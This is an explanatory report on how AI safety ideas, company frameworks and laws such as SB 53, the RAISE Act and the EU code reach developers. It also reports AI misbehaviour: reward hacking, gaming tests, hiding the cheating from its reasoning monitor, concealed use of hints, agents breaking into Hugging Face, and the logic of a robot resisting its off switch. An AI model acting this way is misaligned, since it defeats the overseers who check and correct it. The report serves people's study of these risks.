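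AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it is that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was about 18%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least a 25% chance. Nobody has a track record of predicting extinction, so these answers are poor estimates of the risk. They are better evidence of what researchers believe, and they make it hard to claim that researchers in general dismiss the danger.

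But researchers who see a substantial chance of catastrophe don't agree about what to do. When AI Impacts asked which pace of development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 34% chose slower and 29% chose the current pace. Even if everyone who chose "slower" was among the 51% who gave catastrophe a 10% chance or more, about a third of that 51% would still have preferred the current pace or a faster one.

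They also worry more about other problems. Portfolio reports that 83% considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. In another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. The results are compatible, because someone can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about something else. Such a developer might fund a safety team but be unwilling to delay a product for safety reasons.

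In the 2024 round, 72% of the researchers surveyed wanted more or much more AI safety research. Earlier, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* found that 68% favoured giving safety higher priority, compared with 47% in 2016. Each survey asked whether safety should get more priority than it had at the time, so these figures don't show how much safety work researchers would consider enough. It is also easy to want more research when you don't have to pay for it or wait for the results.

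The AI Impacts survey probably under-represents people at the frontier companies, which is its main weakness here. Those companies publish less than they used to at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents. The answers are also nearly two years old. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a newer poll, which the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. Almost 40% of 103 published AI researchers thought developers should slow down work on the most advanced systems. The sample is small, but the share is close to the 34% from 2024, even after a year full of alarming news.

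### People at the leading companies

Interviews give more direct evidence about developers, but their samples are even smaller. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven of the researchers worked at frontier companies and four used to. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth, in which each AI system quickly builds a better one.

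If that pattern is general, the people closest to the technology take this argument more seriously than university researchers. They may have better information, since they see unreleased systems. They may also have joined these companies because they already expected AI to become extremely powerful. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and recruited ten of their 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations, so the sample probably overrepresents people who like thinking about such questions.

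The nonprofit Palisade Research has also published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says it is at least 10%, a risk he considers absurdly high. He stays because he believes his work directly reduces the risk. Palisade admits that its sample is unrepresentative, because it found people through its own contacts and members of safety teams are heavily over-represented.

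These interviews show that some people inside the companies have heard the arguments and believe them, but those people may not be the ones who decide what to build. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI fail at different steps. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes posts in which he wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but "are locked in a race to get there first".

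If Coxon is right, explaining the danger more clearly might help at OpenAI but would do little at Anthropic, where the obstacle is what the company would lose by slowing down. Coxon's view is one former employee's impression of two large organisations, and OpenAI's pauses do not fit it well. Irving doubts that the race is such a good excuse for not slowing down. He told Reuters that the companies overestimate how much this is purely a coordination problem, and that they could stop unilaterally.

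### A field that mostly talks to itself

Safety researchers partly blame themselves for how few of their colleagues know their work. *Big Picture AI Safety* is based on interviews with 17 safety experts in 2023 and early 2024, which included a question about the field's mistakes. They did not agree on one answer, but common complaints included that the field relied too much on theoretical argument, was too insular, and put people off with weird or extreme views. Several criticised MIRI, and no MIRI staff were available to reply.

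AI safety researchers had reasons to work outside mainstream academia. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Academic publishing is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in frontier AI research. Many researchers therefore post their results on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts alignment work alongside essays on transhumanism.

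Krueger once listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual places: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy. The first reason is surprising if the aim is to influence how other people build AI. That belief also hurts the research itself. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, keep reinventing existing methods.

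But the safety field's insularity may matter less for the leading developers than for everyone else, because many safety researchers used to work at these companies or have friends and partners who work there now. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier companies. An idea on LessWrong may reach an engineer at Anthropic within hours but never reach a robotics professor. This works well only if the developers who need the idea have friends in the field, and a careless developer in another city, or one that starts from a downloaded model, probably has none.

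Companies also filter the research they publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed the company's research papers and commented mostly on how the work would look. The employee said this affected which projects people were willing to start. Other developers may therefore never hear of a danger that one company has already found. Transformer's criticism of the field is more credible because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the research that Transformer criticises.

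### Learning from human feedback

In 2017, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues tested an early form of RLHF in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted a way to train an AI to do things that people can recognise but can't easily define with a formula, such as a good backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated one-legged robot and picked the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could do backflips.

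This was partly safety research, since the problem with Omohundro's chess robot is a badly written formula. The work also revealed a weakness of the method almost immediately. A simulated hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

The method became popular because it made language models much more useful, an unusual benefit for a precaution. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, although OpenAI also had to pay people to write and compare answers.

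Google, Anthropic and Meta adopted the method or close variants of it, as did Chinese developers including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Meta collected more than a million human comparisons for its Llama 2 models in 2023, when LeCun was its chief AI scientist. A company did not have to believe that AI might escape human control to want a chatbot that follows instructions. Developers can adopt an idea from safety research without sharing the concern behind it if the idea is profitable.

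However, the method spread without the concern behind it. Christiano had worked on human feedback so that researchers could get a simple method working and then move on to harder problems. These include how to supervise a system whose work people can't judge, and how to notice when a system behaves well only because it expects people to check. Developers had a strong commercial reason to adopt human feedback and a weaker one to work on the harder problems.

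Nearly every leading developer now uses a technique that Christiano helped invent. He defended the work in his 2023 essay, but he clearly doesn't believe that its wide use has made AI safe, and he is more worried than ever about what developers might build. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

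### Assistance games

Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley proposed a more thorough remedy for badly written goals, the assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described in 2016. In this game, a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows. The machine has to learn about the goal from what the person says and does. Because the machine is uncertain about the goal, it has an incentive to let the person correct it.

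This changes the off-switch problem. Suppose a robot is considering an action that it estimates has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10.

- If it acts at once, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, it gets 0.
- If it waits and lets the owner decide, and the owner always decides correctly, it can expect 0.6 × 10 = 6.

The robot therefore leaves the off switch alone, without needing a ten-point penalty for disabling it. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability m, waiting is worth 6 − 10m, which is still better than acting as long as m is below 0.4. But a robot that is certain its action is worth +10 would expect only 10(1 − m) from waiting, so it would do better by not letting a fallible owner interfere. The safeguard works only if the robot is uncertain about the right things.

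The idea was widely publicized. Russell put it into the 2020 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the leading textbook, which he wrote with Peter Norvig. Students now read in its opening chapter that giving a machine a fixed goal is a mistake. Many engineers at AI companies must have owned a copy of some edition.

Yet no leading developer appears to have trained its main models by solving an assistance game. Until recently, researchers had tried the approach mostly in very simple settings. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues got it to work in a version of the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a house without knowing which house the person has in mind. The assistant reduced the number of actions people needed. This is progress, but Minecraft is far simpler than the work people give to language models. To play an assistance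 game properly, the machine needs a list of everything its user might want and a good model of how people's behaviour reflects what they want, and nobody knows how to write either for a general assistant.

Training on human feedback resembles Russell's idea in that the machine learns a goal from people. But the usual version keeps only a single predicted score, which the model is then trained to maximise. This discards the uncertainty that gave the robot a reason to wait. A developer who uses human feedback this way has therefore adopted the part of Russell's idea that makes assistants better, but not the part meant to make them accept correction.

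Work on assistance games seems to have stalled at applying the idea. This is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that early safety theory would fit later systems badly, even though Russell's idea is much closer to practice than the work Karnofsky was criticising. It doesn't show that developers would refuse to use the idea if someone made it work, because they haven't had to make that choice.

### Keeping a model's reasoning informative

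Like o1, many leading models now write out their reasoning before they answer. A person or another AI model can check that reasoning for signs of trouble. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that cheated on programming tests and often revealed this in its reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack". When they penalised the model for such reasoning, it learned to leave it out but kept cheating.

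In July 2025, about 40 researchers, including Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The researchers asked developers to preserve their ability to monitor models' reasoning, measure how much it reveals, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train and release models. A developer that did this might have to give up a more efficient design because it reasons in numbers that nobody can read. The developer might also have to leave embarrassing thoughts in a model's reasoning, because training them away would teach the model to hide them.

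Unlike human feedback, this restraint doesn't make a product better. The reasoning is also an imperfect guide to what a model is doing. Anthropic had found a few months earlier that when its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model used a hint to answer a question, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. A developer could decide that such unreliable information isn't worth much sacrifice, but catching a quarter of a model's misdeeds is much better than catching none, especially if the model misbehaves repeatedly.

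It is hard to tell which developers follow the advice, because outsiders can't watch a model being trained. OpenAI has done the most in public. In the March 2025 paper, it warned against penalising a model's reasoning, and in December it published tests for measuring how much reasoning reveals. Anthropic also treats readable reasoning as something to protect, but it disclosed in 2026 that mistakes in its training had exposed some of its models' reasoning to scoring programs. A program with access to the reasoning may reward a model for thoughts that merely look good.

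DeepSeek, by contrast, said in its January 2025 paper on R1 that it judged whether the model's responses were harmless by looking at the reasoning as well as the final answer. The July paper warned about this kind of pressure, but nobody had published that advice by January. In the same paper, DeepSeek reported that it had rewarded R1 for reasoning in one language instead of mixing several, which slightly reduced the model's performance. Even a developer with few public safety commitments accepted that loss to make the reasoning easier to read, though it did so for its users' convenience.

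As of 2026, developers have partly adopted the policy, judging mostly by their own statements. Following it has also been easy so far, because the most capable models still reason largely in words. The break-in at Hugging Face gave developers a reason to value it, since the aims of hundreds of agents are much easier to work out if the agents leave text that people can read. According to SMARTmania, investigators concluded that most of the agents involved were trying to find out how their test scored them and to outwit it.

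### Grading the developers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, publishes the AI Safety Index, which grades developers on the whole range of their practices. For the December 2025 edition, its staff collected evidence on 35 indicators from published documents and an optional company questionnaire. The indicators covered six areas, including risk assessment, present harms and plans for controlling AI as capable as people. A panel of outside experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged the grades.

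| Company | Overall grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI, Z.ai | D |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | D− |

On the usual American scale, an A is worth 4 points, a C+ 2.3 and a D− 0.7. By these experts' standards, the most careful companies were therefore 1.6 points ahead of the least careful, but still 1.7 points short of an A. No company scored above a D on planning for the control of highly capable AI, which is the subject of most safety theory.

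The grades deserve some suspicion. Panels for the index have included Russell and Krueger, who are distinguished experts but also long-standing critics of the companies. Someone who shares LeCun's views might have graded the same evidence quite differently. The index also rewards disclosure, so a company that takes good precautions without describing them will do badly. This may hurt Chinese developers in particular, since they answer to different rules and have published less about their safety work. Google DeepMind complained that its approach to safety went well beyond what an earlier edition had captured.

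A good grade also doesn't guarantee good results. OpenAI shared the top grade seven months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in doesn't make the grade wrong, because OpenAI was also running some of the most capable agents, and a developer with weaker agents may have avoided such an incident only because they couldn't have carried out the attack. But the index measures what developers say and do about safety much better than it measures how safe their systems are.

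### What the ideas that spread had in common

The table compares the three ideas at each step.

| | Human feedback | Assistance games | Informative reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have developers heard of it? | Yes | Probably, through the textbook | Yes, at the leading companies |
| Do they have to believe in the danger? | No, since it improves the product | Perhaps not, if it makes better assistants | Yes |
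| Can they apply it? | Yes | Only in simple settings | Yes, though mistakes are easy |
| What does it cost? | Little, and the product repays it | Unknown | Little so far |
| Do leading developers use it? | Nearly all | Apparently none | Some, by their own account |

Of the three ideas, developers have used human feedback the most. It fitted existing models, cost little and made money. Informative reasoning also fits existing models and costs little, but it makes no money, and developers have adopted it less consistently. Assistance games had the most distinguished publicity and have been used the least. Being well known is evidently not enough to get an idea adopted, and a commercial benefit seems to help a great deal.

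Three cases can't show much more than that, because the helpful features occur together. Human feedback was both easy to apply and profitable, so we can't tell from its success which mattered more. Perhaps developers mainly use ideas that their own staff bring them, which would explain the three cases just as well. Christiano and his co-authors worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and many of the people who wrote the paper on reasoning also worked at leading developers, while assistance games came from a university. Amodei and Shane Legg both co-wrote the 2017 paper on human feedback, so they didn't need to learn about the method from a textbook.

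The cases are also famous, and a fairer sample would include the many safety ideas that hardly anyone remembers. Developers may have ignored some that were useful and easy to apply. Others were probably wrong, in which case developers were right not to use them.

The explanations would be easier to separate if there were a safety idea that was easy to apply, came from inside a leading company and required a large sacrifice. Informative reasoning could become such an idea. If a developer finds that its models do much better when they reason in a form nobody can read, it will have to choose between the better model and the ability to check what the model is thinking. Its rivals will face the same choice, and those that never believed in the danger will readily choose the better model.

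## Rules for developers who would not adopt safety measures themselves

A developer that does not believe in a danger may still take precautions against it if the law requires them. Safety theory can therefore influence a developer even if nobody there reads it. A careful company puts the theory into practice, other companies promise to do the same, and a legislature then makes it a legal requirement. Safety frameworks have gone through all these stages since 2023. In a safety framework, a developer publishes which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and which safeguards it will have ready before it goes further.

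### Anthropic's policy of 2023

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, first suggested such policies, according to Anthropic. On 19 September 2023, Anthropic became the first major AI company to publish one.

In 2023, Anthropic modelled its Responsible Scaling Policy loosely on the safety levels of biology laboratories. It put Claude 2, its best model at the time, on level 2, for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it completed half of a set of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic guessed that a level 4 model might be able to copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely. Omohundro had predicted the same behaviours for his chess robot in 2008, and Anthropic was now planning to test for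 them.

Anthropic promised to pause training if a model reached a level before the safeguards for that level were ready. It would test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, which counts better methods as well as more chips. It also designed the tests to give a warning at a sixth of the effective computing power at which a model would become dangerous. If a model becomes dangerous at 60 units, for example, the warning comes at 10. A model that passes its test at just under 10 units is tested again at just under 40, while there is still time to stop.

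The policy bound only Anthropic, whose board could change it. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic wrote that it would like all frontier developers to adopt something similar.

### How the rivals changed it

In December 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, which graded models from low to critical in four areas of risk. OpenAI promised not to release a model that was still above "medium" with safeguards in place, and not to continue developing one that was still above "high". Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and planned to have it running by early 2025. It aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power. If it used Anthropic's margin, a model that passed at just under 10 units would next be tested at just under 60, so Google DeepMind needed to set lower warning thresholds to be equally safe.

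In a footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic said it would not use a rival's dangerous model to excuse its own. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind wrote that its precautions might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. After Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026, all three developers had made some of their precautions depend on what their rivals did.

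### The promise in Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the UK government announced that 16 companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks. They included OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, but also the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. More companies had joined by February 2025.

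Each company promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, to explain how it chose them, and to check whether its models had crossed them. Companies were to seek advice on the thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate", according to the text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that a company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below its threshold.

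The Seoul commitments looked as strict as Anthropic's policy and covered many more developers, but they left out most of the details that made Anthropic's promise easy to check. They set no levels and no testing schedule. A company could set its threshold at an ability that no model was likely to have for ten years, and nobody had the power to overrule it.

There was already some reason to doubt such promises. At the earlier Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers had agreed to let governments test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give Britain's AI institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly.

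### How well the companies kept it

The companies had until a summit in Paris in February 2025 to publish their frameworks. The next month METR (2025) counted nine new policies besides those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and noted that IBM and Samsung had published similar documents. By that count, most signatories published something. But xAI released only a draft by the deadline and finished its framework in August. Zhipu was not among the companies METR counted, and it still had no framework for GLM-5.2 in 2026.

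Publishing a framework is the easiest part of the promise to keep. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues, including Papadatos of SaferAI, graded twelve of the frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost no company had put a number on the risk it would tolerate or said clearly which abilities would make it pause development. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%.

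These scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since the criteria come from industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. They are also based on what companies wrote, and a company's practices may be better or worse than its document. There is less evidence about whether companies follow their frameworks. In one disputed case, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a safety report only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, but Google said it was keeping them.

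### The European code and the Californian law

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that gives them one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it obeys the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

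That chapter, whose text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is the closest of the later rules to Anthropic's original promise. A developer may go on developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, with a margin for error. The developer still chooses its own test of what is acceptable, as under the Seoul commitments, but it must justify that choice to the Commission's AI Office and submit its full framework. It must also give independent evaluators access to its models, unless those models count as similarly safe to others already assessed.

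Under one exemption, which reverses Anthropic's footnote, developers do not have to protect a model from theft if a more capable one is already free to download. This makes sense for each developer, because a thief would gain little. But it also means that whichever developer releases the most capable freely downloadable model determines which models the others have to protect.

In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. He later signed SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a less strict successor to SB 1047. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

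SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with revenue above $500 million a year. These large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how they manage the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" when they use it internally. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework.

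SB 53 makes a developer's safety promises legally binding but lets the developer write them. This gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that commits to two months of tests can be fined for releasing a model after one month, while a rival that commits only to "appropriate" tests can release after a week. A developer can also weaken its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

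### What 2026 added

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, test models, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

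New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same thresholds as California but gives developers 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report a critical safety incident. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened a portal on 10 November where large developers must register. Every three months, they must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A new state-backed research centre will help officials review the frameworks. The bill legislators passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models, but the final version the governor signed in March 2026 does not include that ban.

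Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes that SB 315 also requires independent audits of developers' compliance. The audit requirement starts only in 2028, but it addresses a serious weakness in the other state laws, which rely heavily on developers' self-reporting.

| Stage | Whom it binds | What they must do if a model is too dangerous | Who can object |
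|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Anthropic | Pause | Its own board |
| Seoul, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Not develop or deploy it | Nobody with legal power |
| EU code, 2025 | Developers that sign | Not proceed until the risk is acceptable | The Commission |
| California, from 2026 | Large developers | Whatever their own framework says | The state attorney general |
| New York, from 2027 | Large developers | Much the same as in California | State officials |

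The reporting rules may miss the small failures that LeCun expects developers to learn from. Under SB 53, most kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or at least a billion dollars of damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without hurting anyone, so OpenAI had to report the break-in under this law only if the agents' actions count as deceiving OpenAI. When a developer reports an incident, the public sees only an anonymised annual summary, which may not tell other developers enough to avoid the same mistake.

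These laws could also change soon. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Two months later the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to a similar bill in Utah, which then died in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the Act's sponsors released an outline on 19 November that would let stricter state laws survive. Nobody had published the full text by the end of that month.

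### The White House accord

The federal government has so far preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which nobody can enforce in court. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

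On paper, the accord goes further than California or New York on auditing. It also includes Meta, which refused to sign the European code. However, a company that dismisses its auditor after a bad report breaks no law. The state laws may unintentionally give the accord a little force. California forbids large developers to make materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so a company that falsely claimed to be following the accord might face a fine.

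By signing, all six parties had also just accepted some public responsibility for safety. The accord does nothing about a developer that was not invited or would not have come.

### The four careless developers again

Suppose the four companies from the earlier example, which were careless because of ignorance, disbelief, haste and indifference, all train large enough models and earn enough for these laws to apply.

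The warehouse firm benefits most clearly. Its engineers now have to describe how they would handle a model that gets around oversight, so someone there has to learn what getting around oversight involves.

The director of the robotics lab still thinks the concern about danger is confused. In California, she can write a short framework with thresholds she is sure her robots will never reach, but a European official can ask her to justify them. The law can work even if she doesn't believe in the danger, as long as the official understands it well enough to notice a bad answer. The experts who led the drafting of the European code's safety chapter wanted 100 staff for the Commission's AI safety unit, and warned that the unit would lose talented people to better-paid jobs.

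The assistant company put off its tests because of its rival, so a rule that binds both companies can help it a great deal. In the race model, a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1 left a 70% chance of disaster. If the law forbids safety levels below 0.7, this changes. The other team can overtake a completely safe leader only by cutting its own safety below 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, which is illegal. The leader can therefore choose complete safety, and the chance of disaster falls to zero, even though the law requires less than complete safety.

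In reality, nobody can measure safety on a scale from 0 to 1, and the laws in California and New York set no minimum level of it. They would let the assistant company and its rival each promise only a week of tests.

The investment fund is the hardest to influence. If its founder thinks he has a one in ten chance of getting caught, a $1 million fine costs him $100,000 on average, which is trivial compared to the profits he expects. He also plans to keep his trading agent to himself, so he will not have to publish the report California requires when a developer makes a model available to others. He would have to send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, but he could make his assessments superficial.

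An employee might report him. SB 53 gives special protection only to whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and a fund that does not care about the risk may not employ anyone in such a job. Other employees have to rely on California's general law, which protects them if they report a violation.

### Small firms, foreign developers and altered models

The test above assumed that all four companies were large. In California, a start-up that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations but has little revenue must publish basic facts about the model and report critical incidents. It does not need a framework, and the clause on fines mentions only large developers. A company that plans to sell nothing until its AGI is ready could therefore train a very powerful model with few legal duties, unless a rich parent company's revenue counts towards the threshold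 for large developers.

California's legislators acknowledged this gap in SB 53, writing that smaller firms might pose a catastrophic risk in the future and that the state might then need another law. The European rules have no minimum revenue. They presume that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, though they let small companies comply in simpler ways.

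New York's law can apply to foreign developers because it covers models that developers build, deploy or operate even partly in the state, regardless of where the company is headquartered, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. But a fine has little effect on a company with no money or staff in the country. A government can block a foreign company's paid service, but it can't remove an open-weight model from the computers of everyone who has downloaded it that way.

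A foreign model may also be too small for the rules to cover. DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text), using 37 billion of its parameters for each one. A standard estimate of training compute is six times the product of these numbers, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of the European threshold and about 3% of the American one, yet the model competed with some of the best in the world in early 2025.

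People who alter a published model are even further out of reach. SB 53 counts the computing power used for both the original training and later changes toward its threshold. But its definition of a frontier developer seems to cover only people who have used, or intend to use, that much computing power themselves, which would exclude someone who strips the safeguards from a model in an afternoon. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who alters a model normally takes on the developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original computing power. Ordinary criminal law still applies, but only after that person attacks someone.

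The rules can still affect the developer that originally publishes the model. The European code calls for safeguards that withstand retraining by other people, and suggests keeping the weights private at first. These measures help only if the developer is within Europe's reach and nobody else publishes an equally capable model. The second condition is unlikely to hold for long, because open-weight models are only a short time behind the leading closed ones.

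### Objections to writing this into law

One objection is that AI safety is too immature to put into law. Developers cannot reliably tell whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and a law requiring today's tests might force companies to keep using them after better ones appear. Existing laws mostly avoid this by requiring developers to have a framework but letting them choose the tests. The European code calls for methods that are at least state of the art, and California's technology department must recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year.

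This is a good reply, but the less a law specifies about tests, the more it depends on the developer's judgement, which a careless developer lacks. The thresholds based on computing power are also already out of date in some ways. The chairs who drafted the European chapter meant it for about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years.

Another objection is that rules favour large companies, which can afford lawyers. Matt Schruers, who runs a trade group for technology companies, argued that inconsistent state laws are particularly expensive for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is plausible for the many state laws on chatbots and privacy. The objection is much weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because both exempt small companies from most duties,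 and anyone who can pay for 10^26 operations can probably pay someone to write a framework. But exemptions that answer this objection add to the complaint about gaps, because they cover reckless start-ups as well as harmless ones.

Schruers also warned that some services might leave states with difficult rules. The usual reply is that these laws apply wherever a developer has customers, so a developer gains nothing by moving its offices out of New York if it keeps operating there. Giving up its New York customers to avoid publishing a framework would be foolish. But this reply depends on the duties being light. If a state ordered a year's pause, leaving might be worthwhile, and the work could move to a country with no rules. Strict rules therefore need either international agreement or control over something that developers cannot easily move.

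### Controlling the chips

Computing power may be the best target for such rules. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that computing power is easier to govern than data or ideas, because chips are physical objects that officials can count and withhold, and very few companies can make the most advanced ones.

A large training run is visible because of the chips and electricity it needs. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so a run of 10^26 operations would use about 32,000 of them for three months. A building with that many chips uses tens of megawatts of electricity, and its owner has to buy or rent the chips from someone.

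Governments could require chip makers to record who buys large numbers of chips, and data centres to report customers who rent enough for a frontier training run. Officials could then check whether each customer had registered and published a framework. In 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A stronger rule would allow suppliers to serve only developers that had passed an audit. The investment fund might ignore a fine, but it could not train its model if nobody would sell or rent it the chips. The rule would depend on a few suppliers with a lot to lose, and much less on the founder's conscience.

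The United States currently uses its control over chips mainly to hold back China. Members of Congress pushed for stricter export controls in November 2026, amid allegations that a data centre company in Singapore had helped supply restricted chips to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Export controls can delay careless developers abroad, but they delay careful ones just as much, and they do not limit how many chips careless American developers can buy.

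Control over chips would also weaken with time. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that takes 32,000 chips today would take 4,000 in two years and 500 in four. To keep detecting such projects, officials would have to monitor ever smaller purchases, including more by universities and ordinary businesses. Someone who only wants to strip the safeguards from a published model needs so few chips that no supplier would notice. Chip controls would also give officials the power to decide who may build advanced AI, which a government could use against its critics or to help a favoured company.
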